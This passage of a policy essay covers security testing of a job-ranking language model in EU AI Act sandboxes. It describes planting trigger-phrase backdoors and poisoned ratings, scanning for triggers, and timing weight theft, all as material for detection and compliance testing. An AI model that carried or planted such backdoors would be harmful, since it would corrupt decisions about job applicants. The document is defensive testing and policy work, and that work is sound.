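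Spain set up a pilot sandbox for high-risk systems by royal decree in November 2023, before the AI Act became law. Its requirements closely followed the proposed Act. Participants had to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, manage risks and the quality of their data, and keep technical documentation. They then assessed their own compliance and submitted the result to the authority. The decree did not prescribe a test for poisoning or weight theft, so participants faced the same uncertainty about what counts as "appropriate" security as providers do under Article 15.

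Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, used early experience from the pilot sandbox to publish guidelines in December 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The guidelines, which include a guide to cybersecurity, are advisory, but companies outside the pilot can use them too. Such guidance may be the most valuable product of a sandbox, because even a busy one can admit only a small share of the companies that need advice.

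Hidalgo (2026), in *Qué es un 'sandbox'*, goes further and proposes linking Europe's sandboxes in a common, permanent structure, so that authorities learn from one another's projects. Hidalgo is head of AI at Adigital, an association of Spanish digital companies whose members would benefit from quicker access to the market. The proposal is still sensible for security tests. An authority that supervises three projects a year will see too few poisoned models, if any, to work out how reliable a scanner is. Twenty-seven authorities that used the same test and recorded false alarms the same way would have useful figures much sooner.

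Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in 2025, brings companies that use generative AI together with specialist testing firms. The tests can cover risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads. The scheme focuses on finished applications, so it offers little help in detecting poisoned training data or the theft of weight files. Participants also don't receive evidence for a legal conformity assessment like the one in the EU. But they work with professional AI testers, whereas an EU authority may first have to find such testers, and Article 57 doesn't require it to involve them in every project.

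## An example of a sandbox test plan, and what its results prove for compliance

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 18,000 past job applications that recruiters have rated. It sells the result as an online service that ranks job applicants, and keeps the tuned weights private. The company, its test plan and its pass marks are hypothetical, and no law requires these particular tests. A company like this could well get into a sandbox, though. Ahern reports in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that Spain's pilot accepted 12 of 44 applications, including a system that checks candidates' applications against job requirements.

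The start-up and the authority agree on the tests and pass marks before any testing starts. The CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note that collects the views of academics, officials and practitioners, recommends a fixed protocol to reduce later disputes about which results count. The tests also have to come early, because under the European Commission's draft rules the two sides must agree any extension at least 30 days before the project's planned end. A company that fails a test in the last month may therefore have no time to repeat it.

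### The attackers in the plan

The plan covers someone who has tampered with the downloaded model, and a data supplier or recruiter who slips altered ratings into the fine-tuning data. Either attacker could make a chosen phrase lift any application to the top of the ranking. The plan also covers a criminal or an employee who tries to copy the tuned weights. It leaves out intelligence services, and model publishers skilled enough to build a backdoor that no efficient test can find. A small company can't rule out these two threats by testing, and the plan should state this, because customers may otherwise assume that a pass covers both threats.

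The start-up spends most of its testing budget on poisoning, because theft of the tuned weights matters less here than it would for a closed model. Anyone can download the base model, so a thief would gain a better ranker of job applicants but no new general abilities. Theft could still do some harm, because the tuned model may have memorised personal details from the applications, and a thief could test phrases on a private copy until one raised an applicant's rank.

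### Origin checks and the poisoning trial

The start-up calculates the hash of the downloaded model file and compares it with the one its publisher lists. For each batch of applications, it records the supplier, the date, the people who gave the ratings and any language model that wrote or rewrote any of the text. To pass, every file and batch must have a matching hash or a documented source, and the start-up discards the rest. This takes a few days at most and catches a look-alike model or a file that somebody altered after publication, but not poisoning that happened before publication.

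For the planted-poison trial, an outside tester divides the 18,000 applications into 100 batches of 180:

- 30 batches each contain a backdoor with an invented trigger word
- 30 contain fluent applications that link an ordinary phrase to a high rating
- 10 contain text from a model with a hidden preference for one employer
- 30 stay as they were

The tester gives every planted poisoning its own wording and trigger, so each counts as a separate test. The start-up's staff then run their normal checks without knowing which batches the tester changed. A batch counts as found only if the staff can point to at least one altered application, since a vague suspicion wouldn't tell them what to delete.

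To pass, the start-up must detect all 60 batches of the first two kinds and raise false alarms on no more than three of the 30 clean batches. It reports the result for the ten batches with a hidden preference but sets no pass mark for them. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested on such data flagged at most about 5% of it, so a pass mark would guarantee failure.

### What finding all 60 shows

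If the staff find all 60 planted poisonings, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 5% (3 ÷ 60, using the formula for planted-poison trials). Checks that missed 5% of such poisonings would have only a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of finding all 60.

This bound applies only to the two kinds of poisoning that the tester planted, mixed equally. For invented trigger words alone, 30 out of 30 were caught, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate. The trial gives no bound for kinds of poisoning that the tester didn't plant. It measures what share of attacks would get through if somebody made them. It can't show whether anybody has, so a 5% miss rate doesn't mean that 5% of the company's data is poisoned.

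A perfect score is also a strict pass mark. Checks that miss only 1% of poisonings would fail the trial about 45% of the time, because the chance of finding all 60 is 0.99^60, or 55%. If the tester plants 93 poisonings and allows one miss, a pass supports the same 5% bound, and the same checks pass about 76% of the time. The start-up has to weigh the work of planting 33 more against the risk of failing by chance.

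The start-up also has to report every attempt. Checks with a true miss rate of 5% have a 4.6% chance of passing a single trial, but about a 21% chance of passing at least one of five fresh trials. If it showed the authority only the successful trial, the 5% bound would be wrong.

The limit on false alarms is much looser than it looks, because with three false alarms in 30 clean batches, the true rate could be as high as 24%. That rate is acceptable for the start-up, whose staff can read a flagged batch of 180 applications by hand, but it wouldn't be for a developer with millions of documents.

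### The backdoor scan

The start-up scans both the downloaded model and the tuned one with Microsoft's scanner, which lists possible triggers. The scanner's final step doesn't suit a model that ranks people, so the start-up replaces that step with its own test. It inserts each possible trigger into 50 weak applications and ranks each application against the same 99 others. The model fails if a phrase typically moves a weak application up by more than 20 places and has no obvious relevance to the job.

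The published detection rate, 41 of 47 models, may not hold for this model and this kind of backdoor. To measure the rate, the tester plants a different backdoor in each of 20 copies of the tuned model, and the scan has to find at least 18. If it finds exactly 18, the tester can be 95% confident that the scan detects at least 72% of backdoors of the planted kinds. If it finds only five, a clean result on the real model is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, and the start-up needs another method. The tester deletes the copies afterwards.

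### The copying exercise

At 16 bits per parameter, the full model is 16 gigabytes, and a thief copying one megabyte a second would need almost four and a half hours to take it. But if the start-up used LoRA, only the small addition to the public weights is secret. That file is perhaps 100 megabytes, which a thief could copy in 100 seconds. The company would therefore have almost no time to react, even with an egress limit that would delay the theft of a huge model by weeks.

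The plan therefore relies on controlling and monitoring access. The start-up places decoys and a dummy file beside the real weights, and the dummy file has the same access rules as the weights. Over two months, the tester uses an ordinary employee's account to make ten unannounced attempts to open a decoy or send the dummy file to another machine the company owns. Each attempt must trigger an alarm that reaches a member of staff within 15 minutes. The tester also tries to read the dummy file without a second person's approval, and the system must refuse every time.

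The ten prompt alarms are evidence that the company would learn of a theft, but not that it would stop one, since the copying could be over in 100 seconds. Only the refusals are evidence about prevention, and only for someone with an ordinary employee's account.

### Retesting and incident reports

A high-risk system needs an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, as Longo, Bagni and Seferi point out in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* (2025). Each test result therefore carries the hash of the weights that the company tested, and certain changes lead to a new test:

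- The start-up repeats the scan whenever it retrains the model.
- A new data supplier means new origin checks and a new poisoning trial.
- After a change to the servers or access rules, the tester repeats the copying exercise.
- When researchers publish a relevant new kind of poisoning, the tester adds it to the next trial.

Under the Commission's draft, any follow-up by the authority after the project ends is voluntary, so the retests may stop at that point. The start-up should therefore write them into the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires.

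The start-up also agrees to tell the authority within 24 hours if it suspects real poisoning or unauthorised access to the weights, and to send details within 72 hours. The plan borrows these deadlines from the Cyber Resilience Act, which probably doesn't cover the service. The tester rehearses the procedure once, at a weekend. One person outside the security team holds the list of planted items and scheduled attempts, so staff can quickly check whether an alarm is part of the exercise.

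### How the tests relate to the legal duties

The test results are evidence for the start-up's claim that its measures suit the risk, but passing any number of tests does not make the system compliant with Article 15, which sets no required detection rate. The results belong in the technical documentation and support the risk management system under Article 9. Ahern expects work on risk management to be routine in sandboxes.

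| Test | Legal duty it supports | Evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin checks | Article 10 on data governance; Article 15(5) on data and model poisoning | Matching hashes; a source for every batch | That the original model and data were clean |
| Planted-poison trial | Article 15(5), detecting data poisoning; Article 9 | Number found of each kind; false alarms | Whether the real data contain poison; kinds nobody planted |
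| Backdoor scan | Article 15(5), detecting model poisoning | Result for the real model; number of planted backdoors found | Absence of other or deliberately concealed backdoors |
| Copying exercise | Article 15(5), if theft is a "confidentiality attack"; safeguards in the sandbox plan | Time to each alarm; refused requests | Resistance to stronger attackers and untried routes |
| Retesting | Article 15, security throughout the lifecycle; Article 17 | Dated results tied to a hash | Security between tests |
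| Incident rehearsal | Incident procedure in the sandbox plan | Time until the authority has a report | That staff will notice a real attack |

Accuracy on ordinary applications and discrimination against groups of applicants need separate tests. A ranker could pass every security test and still treat women unfairly because the recruiters who rated the past applications did.

### Whether sandboxes should require such tests

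Sandboxes may not offer technical tests, let alone require them. ZEVEDI (2026), reporting on a German pilot project, lists an environment for training and testing AI among the support a sandbox could provide, but leaves open which functions sandboxes under the AI Act will have. The EU-funded project EUSAiR let applicants to its pilot choose between advice and "digital sandboxing". *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a "core" sandbox, which gives legal guidance, from an "extended" one, which adds structured tests of qualities such as robustness and cybersecurity. These terms have no legal force, and participants would choose which kind of sandbox to use.

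The main argument for compulsory tests is that authorities could compare the results. Buscemi and colleagues complain that developers and regulators face a growing number of unstandardised tests. They propose open-source software that would let users choose tests from a shared library and see the results on a common dashboard. The appliedAI Institute wants a compulsory EU template for exit reports and would admit only companies that agree to let key findings be published.

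However, an authority can compare companies' results even if each used a different filter, as long as they all report how many poisonings of each kind they planted, how many they found and how many clean batches they flagged. It would learn much less if they all ran the same scanner and reported only "passed".

Technical tests can also reveal risks that a legal review can't, as Due, Shah and colleagues point out in *Sandboxing Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper based on workshops with regulators, companies and researchers. A lawyer could read the start-up's data policy and find it excellent even though the staff who apply it miss half the poisoned batches. But the paper also warns against a standard programme for every participant, because their systems and needs differ so much. For example, a company that uses a commercial model through an API can't scan the weights. Due and colleagues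 propose that the authority assess each case and decide which tests it needs.

One contributor to the CybeRights note argues that "outcomes" is a more honest word than "evidence" for a sandbox's results, because a sandbox typically has no hypothesis and no method that guarantees reproducible results. This criticism is fair for many sandbox projects but weak for the planted-poison trial, which has a known number of attacks, blind checks and a pass mark fixed in advance. It is stronger for backdoor scanners. Microsoft's scanner has been public for less than a year, and its published results cover only 60 models. An authority that made the scanner compulsory now might have to replace it before many participants had finished their projects.

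### Learning, cost and small companies

Regulators would probably learn most from failed tests. Several CybeRights contributors want sandboxes to collect failures deliberately, and the note recommends treating a lack of failures as a sign of under-reporting. It also says that difficulty or cost alone is not a reason to relax a requirement. If nine of ten companies missed the same kind of poisoning, the authority should publish guidance on it rather than decide that Article 15 doesn't cover it. The Commission's draft would help, because it requires authorities to publish testing tools that sandboxes develop if the tools have proved relevant and publishing them infringes nobody's intellectual property.

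Longo and colleagues argue that small companies benefit from combined AI and cybersecurity testing. The start-up would get coordinated advice from both authorities, and it would find a weakness before fixing it required an expensive redesign. Their paper and the CybeRights note are not independent support for sandboxes, because the three researchers also organised the workshop behind the note and one of them, Bagni, works at the Commission.

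An obvious objection is the cost. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a report from a data policy think tank, calls sandboxes resource-intensive for both regulators and participants and recommends reserving them for novel, strategically important questions. In the example, if each poisoning took a tester an hour to plant, the planting alone would take about nine working days. Small companies normally take part free of charge, so the authority would bear much of this cost and could then admit fewer of them. Spain already turned away almost three quarters of its applicants. EU governments also recently asked for low administrative burdens in regulatory sandboxes generally, according to The Brussels Times.

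Due and colleagues suggest that a sandbox could save money by referring participants to existing test facilities. That wouldn't help every company, since Longo and colleagues list four active EU testing and experimentation facilities, for agriculture and food, healthcare, manufacturing and smart cities, none of which is an obvious place to test a recruitment system. Due and colleagues also propose joint sandboxes, in which several countries share experts and equipment. This seems more useful for security tests because planted poison and scanners don't depend much on the country, although applications in another language would need new examples.

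It is unclear whether the benefits of a sandbox justify the cost. The CybeRights note reports little robust economic analysis of what participants gain, even though the EU continues to include sandboxes in new laws. Some questions also don't need a sandbox. CIPL points to the UK data protection regulator, which answers innovators' questions within 15 working days. A start-up that only wants to know whether to keep hashes of its training data would be better off with a service like that.

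### False assurance, secrets and deterred applicants

According to Ahern, researchers on financial sandboxes have warned that taking part can create "a false perception of safety and compliance in the market". Compulsory security tests could make this worse, because every company that left a sandbox could advertise a pass. Luxembourg's planned sandbox will reportedly give participants an "assurance of compliance" but no certificate, a distinction that many customers won't notice. The best protection is to publish the failures beside the successes, because few buyers would mistake a result such as "found 60 of 60 simple poisonings and one of ten covert ones" for a guarantee.

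But publication conflicts with the companies' wish for secrecy. Ahern expects some of them to stay out of sandboxes because they would have to show algorithms and trade secrets to an authority that may also deal with their competitors. They may also fear what it will find. CIPL also cites the risks of enforcement and bad publicity. These worries are reasonable, since an authority can suspend a project, and the CybeRights note says authorities should not ignore violations found in a sandbox.

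Secrecy is the easier problem. Spain's pilot promised to keep business secrets permanently confidential, and the CybeRights note suggests non-disclosure agreements, trusted intermediaries, and separate confidential and public reports. In the example, the outside tester could act as the intermediary. The authority would see the full results and how the checks work, while the public version would give the kinds of poisoning and the numbers of detections and false alarms, but not the filters' settings. Even these numbers could help an attacker, so the authority could publish combined figures for several companies.

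Fear of failure is harder to remove while participation is voluntary. Ahern also expects some developers to look for the least demanding sandbox, so a country that required strict tests on its own might lose applicants to its neighbours. The adopted EU rules also make it difficult for one country to act alone. Under their recitals, as Europalov reproduces them, any selection criterion an authority adds should be reasonable, proportionate and justified. A common rule would work better, and the obvious place for it is the template that the European Artificial Intelligence Board writes for all member states.

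### Audits as an alternative

A company could pay a private auditor instead. Ahern expects well-resourced developers to consider independent tests and private "sandbox-as-a-service" companies, which don't expose them directly to a regulator. Advisers on the AI Act have told her something similar about larger firms, though she calls this evidence anecdotal. An audit may also bring a legal benefit that a sandbox can't. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, certification under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme creates a presumption of conformity with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

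A certificate for information security management, such as ISO/IEC 27001, shows that a company has an orderly way of handling security risks. The auditor doesn't have to plant poison in the training data or a backdoor in the model, so the certificate may not show how many attacks the company would miss. The authority also learns nothing from a private audit if the results stay private, and a small company may not be able to afford a good one.

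Companies can do both, however. Buscemi and colleagues note that a provider may bring results from its own tests or a third party's to a sandbox, and the authority can base its guidance on them. An authority could accept a certified audit in place of its own tests if the auditor reports the same metrics as everyone else.

On balance, the case for compulsory reporting is stronger than the case for a compulsory set of tests. If a sandbox plan covers Article 15(5), the company should have to report its tests and their results, including failed attempts. A company that ran no poisoning trial would have to say so. Origin checks are cheap and well understood enough to require of every company. The authority and the company should decide on the other tests case by case, at least until somebody has tried the scanners on many more models.
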